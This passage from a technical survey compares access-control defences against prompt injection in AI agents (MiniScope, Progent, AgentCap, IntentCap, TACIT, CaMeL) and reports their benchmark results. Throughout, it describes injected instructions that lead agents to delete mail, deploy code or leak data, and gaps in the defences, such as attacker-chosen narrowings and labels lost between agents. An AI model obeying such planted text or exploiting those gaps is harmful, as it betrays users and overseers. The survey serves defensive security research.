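CXI adds little delay with an open-weight model, taking about 0.16 milliseconds per case to hide the untrusted text. With commercial models, the extra calls brought a full AgentDojo request to between 9 and 15 seconds. Writing the policy may be more of a burden than the delay. The 24 tools and other endpoints in the evaluation had 149 arguments to classify, 85 of them protected. The first version of the policy had 18 faults, half of them serious, including text with real effects that the author had classified as harmless data.

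### When the value must come from an untrusted page

Suppose the customer asks for a refund on "the order in the email I forwarded". The order number appears only in the email, which anyone could have written. A rule that barred untrusted text from influencing a refund would block this ordinary request.

CXI handles it with a release. Trusted code takes the candidate order number from the email, checks its format, and looks up whether the order belongs to the signed-in customer. If it does, the code releases the number for use only as the order argument. The email cannot set the amount or trigger a second refund. In PACE, the limits derived from the request would have to cover any of the customer's own orders, because the request doesn't specify one.

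With both approaches, whoever wrote the email still has some influence. If the customer has two recent orders, that person can choose between them. The damage is limited to the customer's own orders, and the agent can prevent it by asking which order the customer meant.

An invoice from a new supplier is a harder case because the company has no trusted record to compare the bank account number with. Trusted code can confirm that the number is well formed, but an attacker's account number would pass the same check. ScopeGate would refuse the payment if its policy restricted payments to verified accounts. If a system asks a person for approval instead, that person needs an independent way to check the account number, such as calling the supplier on a known telephone number, because otherwise they can only compare it with the same invoice.

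## Tool registries and permissions by role or by task

A tool registry determines which tools an agent can choose from, whereas ScopeGate, PACE and CXI check a call after the agent has chosen a tool. The simplest registry gives each agent a fixed list of tools suited to its job.

### A reviewer and a publisher

Suppose a software team runs two agents. The reviewer examines proposed code changes, so its registry has tools for reading files and running the project's tests. The publisher releases finished versions, and only its registry has the deployment tool. This is role-based access control, in which an administrator assigns permissions to each role and each agent gets its role's permissions.

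*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a system in which each agent's declaration lists its permitted tools. The system hides all other tools from the model. Roles can also restrict the arguments to a tool. A sample role for network operators allows certain queries only about data centers whose names begin with one of three prefixes.

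A registry prevents some harms entirely by leaving out the tools they require. If a proposed change contains a hidden instruction to deploy it, the reviewer has no tool for doing so, even if the instruction has misled the model. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) applies the same idea to each step of a task. An agent that summarizes an email does not need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting messages, so the design hides risky tools until the task calls for them and a trusted source authorizes them. The software must also reject calls to hidden tools, because a model may produce the name of a tool it can't see. Hiding tools does not prevent misuse of the tools that remain visible.

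Few studies have directly measured how much a filtered registry helps. *Metis* (2026) tested a sub-agent with and without a filtered registry and a permission gate. With both protections in place, the sub-agent saw none of five unauthorized tools, and the gate blocked a forbidden action. When both were removed, it saw all five tools and the action went through. The test had only one case per condition and removed both protections at once, so it cannot show how much the registry contributed.

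### What the test tool adds to the role

Running a project's tests executes the project's code, so the reviewer's registry is less strict than it looks. The reviewer examines changes that other people wrote, and those changes can include new tests. Whoever wrote them can therefore run code on the reviewer's machine without misleading the model, because running tests is part of the reviewer's job.

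| Could the reviewer... | Using only the file-reading tool | Through tests that run under a developer's account |
|---|---|---|
| read the project? | Yes | Yes |
| change the project? | No | Yes |
| read the developer's other files? | No | Yes, any the account can read |
| deploy a new version? | No | Yes, if the code finds a deployment key and can reach the server |

In Miller's terms, the registry lists the reviewer's permissions, but the reviewer's authority also includes whatever the test process can reach. A shell tool likewise extends any role's authority to whatever the shell process can reach. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that coding agents attached file restrictions to individual tools instead of whole processes, and that shell commands bypassed those restrictions.

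The team can limit the reviewer to its intended authority by running the tests in a sandbox that holds a copy of the project, with no network access and no keys. It could also have a separate build system run the tests and return only the results. In either case, an administrator has to check what each tool's process can access, because the tool's name does not show it.

The permissions of different roles can also combine. If the publisher deploys every change that the reviewer approves, a misled reviewer can cause a deployment even though it has no deployment tool. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) analyzes how permissions spread across several agents might combine, so that designers can add approval gates or narrow the permissions before deployment.

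### Tasks that arrive in words

Even a well-designed role permits more than most tasks need. Noyan observes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent every tool its role might need and keep them all available for every task. Granting only what the current task needs would be better, but someone has to work out what it needs.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why an agent's permissions are hard to set in advance by comparing agents with phone apps. The developer of an Android app knows what the app is for and can choose its permissions before anyone installs it. Others can inspect the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed program to inspect and no purpose beyond the user's latest request.

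In one example, a user asks a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, saying that the work is finished. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and it should have no other access to GitLab or to the user's browser session. Because these permissions depend on the user's request, no one could have written them into a policy beforehand.

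The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to write, so its permissions should change. A system could clear the agent's memory and derive a policy from the new request, which is secure but loses context. If it keeps the memory, it has to derive the new policy while that memory contains text that strangers wrote. The agent may also discover that issue 745 depends on another issue, which it would need to read for a good summary. That is a legitimate reason to request more access, but an injected instruction could produce the same request.

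Christodorescu and colleagues recommend policy languages that allow formal reasoning, so software can determine how a new policy changes an agent's overall privileges. Several systems now narrow an agent's authority for each task, and they differ mainly in who writes the policy.

### MiniScope: permissions for a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the OAuth scopes that online services already publish. Each scope permits a set of methods, which are the operations a program can request from the service. If one scope's methods are a subset of another's, MiniScope places it below the other in a hierarchy. It then handles each request as follows:

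1. The agent submits a plan that lists its intended tool calls.
2. A solver finds the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan, keeping any that the user has already granted.
3. If the plan needs more, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow the scope once, for the session or always, or refuse it. Phone operating systems offer similar choices.
4. MiniScope checks every call against the granted scopes. If the call passes, it adds the user's real credentials, which the agent never receives.

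The policy therefore comes from the service's documentation and the user's answers. MiniScope counts the methods each scope permits, then uses a solver to find the set of scopes that covers every call in the plan with the smallest sum of these counts. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the smallest sum, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 methods are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

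Which scope is "smallest" therefore depends on how developers measure size. If they count methods, a scope with one method for deleting files is smaller than a scope with ten methods for reading them, although they can choose other measures. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best answer is unique. Two sets of permissions may both suffice for a task without either containing the other.

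Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. When they asked language models to choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the smallest set in 70% to 83% of cases, and open models in 20% to 34%. On requests that spanned several applications, asking a model raised the total time from about 5 seconds to more than 20.

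In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope prompted for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how the simulated user answered. One simulated user got four times as many prompts when the system prompted for each method separately. The simulation included no real people, so it does not show how carefully anyone would read the prompts.

MiniScope finds the least privilege the agent's plan needs, which may differ from what the user's task needs. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an injected instruction to delete it. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope requests permission to send and delete messages. The user expects a request only for permission to send, so they have to notice that delete was added. If the user has already granted both permissions, MiniScope doesn't ask. MiniScope also does not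 prevent a misled agent from using a granted scope with different arguments, such as sending the reply to the wrong person.

### Progent: rules that a model drafts

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts which tools an agent can call and which arguments it can pass to them. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then drafts rules such as "allow a chat message only to this recipient". Fixed code checks every call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. Organizations can add permanent rules, which the model's rules cannot override.

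The model also proposes new rules as the agent learns more. A new policy is a narrowing if it allows only calls that the current policy already allows, and otherwise an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, determines which it is. Progent applies narrowings automatically, but applies expansions only if an approver, which can be a person or a fixed setting, accepts them.

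Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for Alice's email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's own chat account, so adding the tools for reading those emails and posting the summary is an expansion. Once the agent has looked up the account name, restricting the chat tool to that account is a narrowing. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, adding the email-sending tool would be another expansion, which the approver could refuse.

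In the original tests with GPT-4o, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Both results come from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, so the solver's check blocked nothing. They are evidence that the model drafted good rules, but they don't test the approval step. When a person reviewed the rules, the AgentDojo rate fell to zero. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to read.

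Later tests by other teams support the security result but found a higher cost:

- Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, ran AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. A hand-written attack that took the defense into account succeeded in 2.6% of cases. They tried only one attack template and did not test attacks that a computer had optimized.
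- *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced the harder benchmark of the same name, whose tasks change as the agent works. With Progent and Claude Sonnet 3.5, the agent finished 13.3% of the tasks when no attack was present, and none of the shopping tasks. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) notes that the benchmark's connection to Progent turns policy updates off by default. The low figure may therefore reflect a Progent that could not adapt its rules.

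### AgentCap: a signed permission for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system in which a developer writes the policy before the agent starts. Fixed code checks each proposed call against the policy and either refuses it or issues a token. The token names an action, a resource, an agent and a session, and is digitally signed, which makes it impractical to forge. A gateway checks the token again before passing the call to an MCP server.

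In a sample banking policy for AgentCap, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The agent must first have a valid token for reading the account balance. AgentCap also checks where the recipient value came from and refuses it if it came only from untrusted text. Other rules keep an agent from holding dangerous combinations of tokens, such as one for reading sensitive data and one for sending messages outside the company.

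An agent can pass a token to a sub-agent in the same session. The copy cannot last longer or allow more calls than the original, and it must allow fewer further handovers. But it must keep the same action and resource, so an agent with write access cannot pass on read access alone. This is a limited form of the attenuation that object-capability systems offer.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected instructions in tool outputs.

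| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Fall in harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o sought only a misleading written answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others used arguments that the policy did not protect, or values from fields it had not labeled untrusted. The policies were the same for both models, so those gaps still existed when GPT-5.4 reached zero, and its zeros are partly due to the newer model's behavior.

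The team also ran Progent on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o and no attack, the agent completed 79 of 97 tasks without a defense, 76 with AgentCap and 66 with Progent. Progent's generated rules often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted from the request, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

This comparison favors AgentCap in one respect, because its developers wrote each policy from descriptions of the tools and of the benchmark's own tasks, while real users will ask for things the developers did not foresee. The developers did finalize each policy before running the tests, and they included no rules against particular attacks. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

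### IntentCap: a source for every field

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents IntentCap, a system in which a model drafts permissions and the user sets fixed limits. Each permission, called a lease, is short-lived and covers one operation. A fixed checker accepts or rejects each lease before the operation takes effect.

Only one source may fill each field of a lease. The user supplies the goal, the destinations and any approvals. Workflow instructions supply the procedure, tool schemas supply the form of the call, and the agent's environment, such as documents and tool outputs, supplies data.

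Suppose a user selects two PDF files and asks the agent to extract their tables and report the result as an issue in a named code repository. The PDFs may affect the text of the issue but not the choice of repository. If hidden text in a PDF leads the model to draft a lease for a different repository, the checker rejects the lease because that repository's name is not among the user's selections. The checker also rejects the lease if the agent mistakes a table heading for a repository name.

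Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe action. It also covered all 3,813 harmless actions in another set. When they merged the four sources into one trusted category, the checker accepted 3,593 of 3,823 actions that it should have refused (94%), which is good evidence that separating the sources matters.

The results are preliminary. Replaying recorded events does not show how a live agent would respond to a refusal, and the team has not yet measured delay, how often attacks succeed in complete runs, or attacks on the source labels. IntentCap also takes the user's limits from structured choices, such as selected files. A vague typed request gives the checker less information about those limits.

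### Enforcing a policy on an unknown tool

These systems control whether a tool can run, but they generally depend on its description being accurate. A tool described as only writing a file might also send usage data to its maker. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) combine two methods to try to enforce a given policy on such tools.

An analyzer reads the tool's code and lists its possible effects, such as writing files or using the network. This exposes the hidden reporting, but the analyzer cannot determine which files the tool will write, because the path is supplied with each call. The tool's developer therefore wraps each effect in a small sandbox that receives its own rules for every call. The analyzer confirms that the developer has wrapped every effect and that no code alters the rules before they reach the sandbox. The user's software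 compares the list of effects with the policy before it allows the call.

The team replayed recorded sessions from three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In one harmful version, the agent copied a settings file containing a secret key into a project and then published the project.

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed (of 3) | Harmful versions blocked (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
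| None | 3 | 0 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 | 1 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 | 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each effect | 3 | 3 |

Three scenarios that the team designed itself can show only that the combination is feasible. The prototype handles tools written in Rust, and the method is harder to apply to Python and JavaScript, which developers use for many MCP servers. For a remote server, the user also needs proof that the running program is the one the analyzer examined, and that proof requires special hardware. Above all, the prototype takes its policy as given, so it would enforce a bad policy as written.

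### When the policy's author is misled

The main objection to letting a model draft the policy is that the text that misleads the agent may also mislead the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this objection to Progent, which relies on a model to ignore malicious instructions in tool outputs when it updates the rules. Designers have three replies, but each is incomplete.

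One approach is to show the policy writer only trusted text. Progent's first policy uses only the user's request and the tool list, and on its own it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. But third parties write the descriptions of MCP tools, so a poisoned description could reach the policy writer. Users also paste in text from elsewhere, so IntentCap does not let pasted documents influence destinations or approvals. A trusted request may also be too vague to limit much. For example, "do what Alice's email asks" lets whoever wrote the email choose the actions. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark whose attacks adapt to each defense, found that attacks succeeded considerably more often when the user's request was underspecified.

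Fixed checks on the model's draft are a stronger safeguard because no wording can change their rules, but they can only compare the draft with something already approved. If Progent's current policy allows chat messages to anyone, an injected instruction might lead the model to restrict the recipient to the attacker. The solver would classify that change as a narrowing, and Progent would apply it without asking for approval. The agent would gain no new authority, but it could then send messages only to the attacker. IntentCap would reject the change because nothing in the user's own choices supports that recipient.

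The last reply is to ask the user, which brings back approval fatigue. Progent's 6% is encouraging because users are more likely to pay attention to rare questions. They still have to judge whether the task requires the extra access, and in the to-do example the legitimate expansions of access came from an email, as an attack would.

AgentCap avoids the objection by leaving the policy to a developer, who must then anticipate every task and label every untrusted field. Some of AgentCap's remaining failures involve incomplete labeling.

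### Policies that are too tight or too loose

A policy that is too tight causes failures that people notice. Tasks stop, as they did with Progent's narrow argument rules, or a legitimate operation becomes impossible. AgentCap's analyzer found an example of the second in a customer-service policy. One rule required an agent to hold another permission in order to delete a customer's record, but a second rule forbade holding both permissions at the same time, so no agent could delete a record.

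In AgentCap, each refused call also lowers the agent's trust score. By default, the system revokes the agent's ability to write after two refusals in a row and all its permissions after three. This limits what an agent controlled by an attacker can do, but a stranger who provokes three forbidden calls might also stop a legitimate task.

A policy that is too loose usually causes no visible trouble until someone exploits it. Zhu and colleagues examined the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for their built-in connections to other services, and found six connections with broader permissions than their advertised features needed.

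| Connection (2025) | Methods permitted | Methods under the smallest sufficient permissions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT to Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT to Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT to Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude to Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude to Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's connection to Gmail offered only reading, but its permissions also covered changing and deleting messages. Ordinary use would never have revealed the difference.

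Strict policies can lead users to grant overly broad permissions. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a user tired of permission prompts permanently allows a file-search tool while working on one project. The permission is tied to the tool's name, so a misled agent can later use the same tool to search the user's home folder. A slightly broader policy with fewer prompts might have left the agent with less authority.

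*DelegationBench* (2026) describes AuthBench, a benchmark in which coding agents write least-privilege rules for file access and are scored on whether the rules grant enough access for the task and no more. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), leading models withheld access that a task needed while also granting access that it did not. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) concludes that making a model more cautious or more permissive overall would not solve the problem. A more cautious model might only withhold more of what the task needs.

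The balance should depend on the action. An unnecessary refusal wastes a little time, whether the request is to read a public document or to deploy, but a wrongly permitted deployment can damage a live system. The publisher's deployment tool therefore justifies more questions than the reviewer's file-reading tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that evaluations report wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented.

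Testing can find some excess permissions before an attacker does. *Aletheia* (2026) removes one permission from a coding agent, repeats the task and runs the project's functional tests. The permission was unnecessary for that task if the tests pass with and without it, and if removing it reduced what the agent could reach. Permissions can overlap, so removing access to one file changes nothing if the agent can still read the whole folder. A permission that one task doesn't need may still be necessary for others, so the result is a better reason to withhold it for that task than to delete it from the role.

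## Capabilities in the agent's programming language

An agent can still misuse the data it reads, even when its permissions fit its task exactly. Suppose an agent has to read a private contract and send text to the cloud model that runs it. A sandbox that permits both actions can't keep the contract's text from the model, because neither action breaks the sandbox's rules. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* and propose controlling how data flows inside the programs that the agent writes.

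TACIT is an MCP server that runs code in Scala 3, a general-purpose programming language. Instead of calling tools one at a time, the agent writes a short program. The Scala compiler checks the program before it runs and rejects it if it uses a resource without the right capability. Under the object-capability rule, a program can affect the world only through references it has received. Older object-capability languages enforce this rule while a program runs. TACIT applies it to code written by a model and enforces much of it before the program runs, so the result of the check holds for every input the program might receive.

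### Capture sets and pure functions

A type describes the kind of value a program is handling, such as text or a number. Capture checking, an experimental Scala 3 feature, adds a capture set to the type. This set lists the capabilities the value might use. For example, a function that takes text and writes it to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. `String` is the input, `Unit` means the function returns no useful result, and `{f}` is the capture set. The compiler works out most of these sets.

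A capture set may list more than a function uses, but never less. A value with a smaller set can therefore stand in for one with a larger set. In Scala's notation, where `<:` means "can stand in for":

`A <: A^{f} <: A^{f, g}`

A function that uses both `f` and `g` can't be used where the program permits only `f`. A function with an empty capability set is pure. It can compute a result from its input, but it can't write to a file, contact another machine or change anything outside itself.

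Tracking also makes capabilities more convenient to use. Classical object-capability languages ban global resources because any code could use them, so programmers have to pass each capability through every function that leads to the one that needs it. Scala can allow global resources because a function that uses one has it in its capture set, and so cannot be mistaken for a pure function.

TACIT uses purity to protect private data. When a program reads a file from a directory marked as classified, it receives the text inside a wrapper called `Classified` and cannot take it out. The program can only pass a pure function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the hidden text and wraps the result.

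### A program that compiles and one that does not

Suppose a user wants to know the length of a private report. The agent could write this program:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val report = readClassified("/project/secret/report.txt")
  val size = report.map(text => text.length)
  println(size)
}
```

The function passed to `map` turns text into a number and uses no capabilities, so the compiler accepts the program. The last line shows the number in the user's terminal but sends the agent only `Classified(****)`.

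The next program tries to copy the report into an ordinary file, which the agent could then read:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val report = readClassified("/project/secret/report.txt")
  val out = access("/project/notes.txt")
  report.map(text => out.write(text))
}
```

This function uses `out`, so its type is `String ->{out} Unit`, but `map` requires `String -> Unit`. The compiler rejects the program, so none of it runs. In tests by Odersky and colleagues, models wrote programs with the same fault. The compiler rejects such programs whether the model was following an injected instruction or had made a mistake.

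Some tasks, such as summarizing, require a model to read the private text. TACIT lets a program send wrapped text to a second model that the user trusts, such as one on the user's own machine. The answer comes back wrapped, and the program can save it to a classified file without revealing it to the agent.

### Access that ends with the block

In both programs, `requestFileSystem` creates a capability for one directory that lasts until the block's closing brace. The library checks each path while the program runs and refuses any outside the directory. The compiler stops the program from using the capability after the block ends. A file handle's type includes the file-system capability, and the type of the block's result may not mention that capability, so a program that tries to return a handle for later use doesn't compile. Requests to use the network or run commands work similarly, but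 take a list of host names or program names instead of a directory.

However, the agent's program supplies the directory's name as an ordinary string, so a misled agent could name a larger directory than its task needs. The request limits the agent only if something outside the program decides what the library may grant, and someone still has to write that policy, as with the permission systems described earlier. The wrapper does not depend on the agent's restraint, because the agent does not decide which directories are marked as classified.

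### What TACIT has to trust

Odersky and colleagues assume that the cloud model may be actively hostile, and they treat its code and everything it reads as untrusted. They trust four parts of the system:

- **The Scala 3 compiler**, with capture checking and a "safe mode". Safe mode bans features that would let code drop capabilities from its types, such as unchecked type conversions.
- **The capability library**, through which programs reach files, networks and other programs. Its reusable part is about 1,000 lines of Scala. Programmers can exempt a module from safe mode by marking it as safe, and must then make sure that it is.
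- **The runtime**, which executes the compiled code.
- **The optional local model**, which must not carry private text from one request into its answer to another.

Machine-checked proofs exist for the basic type system behind capture checking, but safe mode still has no comparable proof. An error in any of these parts could let a program that the compiler has accepted leak private data.

TACIT does not address wrong answers or timing leaks. A pure function can take longer on some texts than on others, so an agent that measured the time could learn a little about a private file. Error messages could leak data too, so TACIT hides any error that occurs inside `map`. As a result, a function that failed on private data would seem to have worked while the user saw nothing, and Odersky and colleagues had to warn the agent about this in one set of tests.

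### Tests with secrets in a project

To test the wrapper, the team gave agents a software project with a directory of secrets, such as access keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injection attacks, for 120 trials. Another 11 trials had no injection. In five of these the user asked directly for secrets, and in the other six the user gave a false reason for needing them, such as an emergency password change.

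Two models each ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in either agent's output. The table gives the plain-text results.

| Plain-text secrets | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks in 120 trials with injections | 0 | 3 |
| Leaks in 11 trials with malicious requests | 2 | 8 |
| Share of all trials without a leak | 98.5% | 91.6% |

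The injection attacks rarely worked even without the wrapper, so they were a weak test of it. Most of the improvement was on the malicious requests. But if the types are sound, the content of an attack should make no difference, so the perfect score is mainly evidence that the software implements the design correctly.

The wrapper did not make the agents less useful in the 120 trials of ordinary tasks. Sonnet completed 99.2% with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Without the wrapper, Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

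### Whether models can write the code

Models have few programs that use capture checking to learn from, so the team also tested whether writing such code makes agents perform worse. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for airlines and shops, three models each scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls, averaged over ten runs of each task. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to the clearer form of the tools' results and to the compiler's error messages.

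Compiler errors caused little delay. Between 0.3% and 7.9% of the programs needed another attempt, depending on the model and the domain, and one or two attempts were usually enough. Checking a typical program took less than a second.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax M2.5 resolved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools. The five-issue difference could easily be chance. The team suggests that coding depends more on shell commands, which are awkward to express through the library.

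### Plans and labels in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also has the model write a program, but it tracks data while the program runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but none of the material that tools fetch. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
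2. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. It stores their results as variables, whose contents the planning model does not see.
3. If the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model. This quarantined model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. Every value carries labels that record where it came from and who may read it. A new value inherits the labels of the values used to make it.
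5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the labels on the arguments and allows or refuses the call.

CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities, although they are not references that grant access.

Suppose the plan is to read a chat channel, find Bob's email address there and send him a message about a meeting. A stranger who posts in the channel can't add a step, because the plan already exists. The stranger might still get the quarantined model to return a different address. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources could prevent this, but it would also block a message to Bob's real address, which comes from the same channel.

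CaMeL applies a policy only when the plan reaches a tool call, so a plan may do a lot of work before it fails. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check that examines the possible paths through a plan before it starts. If a path breaks a rule, for example by isolating a computer from the network without approval, the planning model can try to repair the plan.

### Current results for CaMeL

CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in published tests, but how often it keeps the agent from finishing its task varies widely. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies on and off. They ran each of the 16 harmless tasks three times. Some of the attack runs did not finish, so the totals in the attack column differ.

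| Model | Policies | Successful attacks | Harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 |

Fixing the plan in advance alone stopped nearly every attack. In two of the five that succeeded, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, so anyone who controlled the file could control the agent. Adding the policies stopped the remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of harmless runs completed.

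*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks. CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o needed 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output under CaMeL as without a defense.

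CaMeL reduces task completion less with better models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, where one agent divides professional tasks among four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Those two models also needed CaMeL least. In a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, attacks without a defense succeeded in 1.5% of runs with Fable 5 and in none with GPT-5.5. Across all five models, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of runs without a defense and 0.2% with CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and that stronger attacks, which adapt to their target, have succeeded against every leading model tested.

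### TACIT and CaMeL on the same tasks

Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on AgentDojo's four original domains and compared the results with those CaMeL's developers had published for the same two models.

| Tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini-high, CaMeL | o4-mini-high, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
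| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Across both models, each system let through one attack in 1,926. TACIT's failure was harmless. The attack had planted a recommendation for another hotel in some reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counts quoting them as a success for the attacker.

Garby and colleagues describe the completion rates as comparable, but CaMeL did better in six of the eight comparisons and finished far more of the office tasks with o4-mini-high. TACIT's clearest advantage is on the travel tasks with Gemini, where CaMeL almost never succeeded. They note that the TACIT figures come from single runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

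The two security scores are also hard to compare. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack required an action that no sensible plan for the task would include. CaMeL defeats those attacks by committing to a plan first. A TACIT agent can write new code after each result, so it depends on the types for protection in every pairing.

Those types may have been looser in this test than in the secrets test. The instructions to the AgentDojo agent warned that side effects inside `map` would happen immediately, and advised keeping functions passed to `map` pure "when possible". That advice would be unnecessary if the compiler treated every AgentDojo tool as a capability. So the result supports the claim that TACIT can handle these tasks more strongly than the claim that pure functions alone stopped the attacks.

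### Where labels disappear

Odersky and colleagues criticize CaMeL for losing its labels once a value enters a model's context as ordinary text. CaMeL's interpreter attaches labels to variables, and a model's input has no variables. This matters little within a single plan, because the planning model doesn't see the values. It becomes a problem when a value leaves the plan, for instance in an answer that the user asks about in the next turn.

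Peters-Gill and colleagues showed the same weakness between agents. Three agents, each protected by CaMeL, had to summarize a database of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague. A planted instruction in the database had no effect on the agent that read it or on the agent in charge, because both treated it as data. But the agent in charge wrote the summary into its request to the third agent. The third agent's planning model treated that request as trusted, followed the planted instruction in it and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

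Their remedy sends each agent a trusted instruction and, separately, a set of named values that its planning model cannot read. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, no attack succeeded, and the two strongest models' scores on AssetOpsBench fell by less than one further percentage point. Designers can therefore repair the loss of labels at CaMeL's boundaries, at least between agents.

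TACIT avoids the problem for classified data, which reaches the agent only as a row of asterisks. But ordinary files and web pages have no wrapper, and their text enters the model's context without any record of its source. Odersky and colleagues accept that such text can influence the agent. If it leads an agent with write access to a project to delete the project's files, the compiler will accept the program, because the agent has the capability it needs. TACIT therefore protects secrets better than it prevents misuse of the access it grants.

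Garby and colleagues found another gap in CaMeL's labels. A plan might include a step that changes a public variable only if a secret condition is true. If the condition is false, the step doesn't run and CaMeL never labels the variable as secret, so anyone who sees that the variable is unchanged can infer that the condition was false. TACIT's classified data can't leak this way, because a pure function can't change a variable outside itself.

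They propose a small language whose interpreter has a machine-checked proof that labels limit the flow of data. Policies can make exceptions, but the program must state each one explicitly. With GPT-5.2, an agent written in this language completed 36 of the 48 harmless banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL did with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment based on a file that the attacker had replaced.

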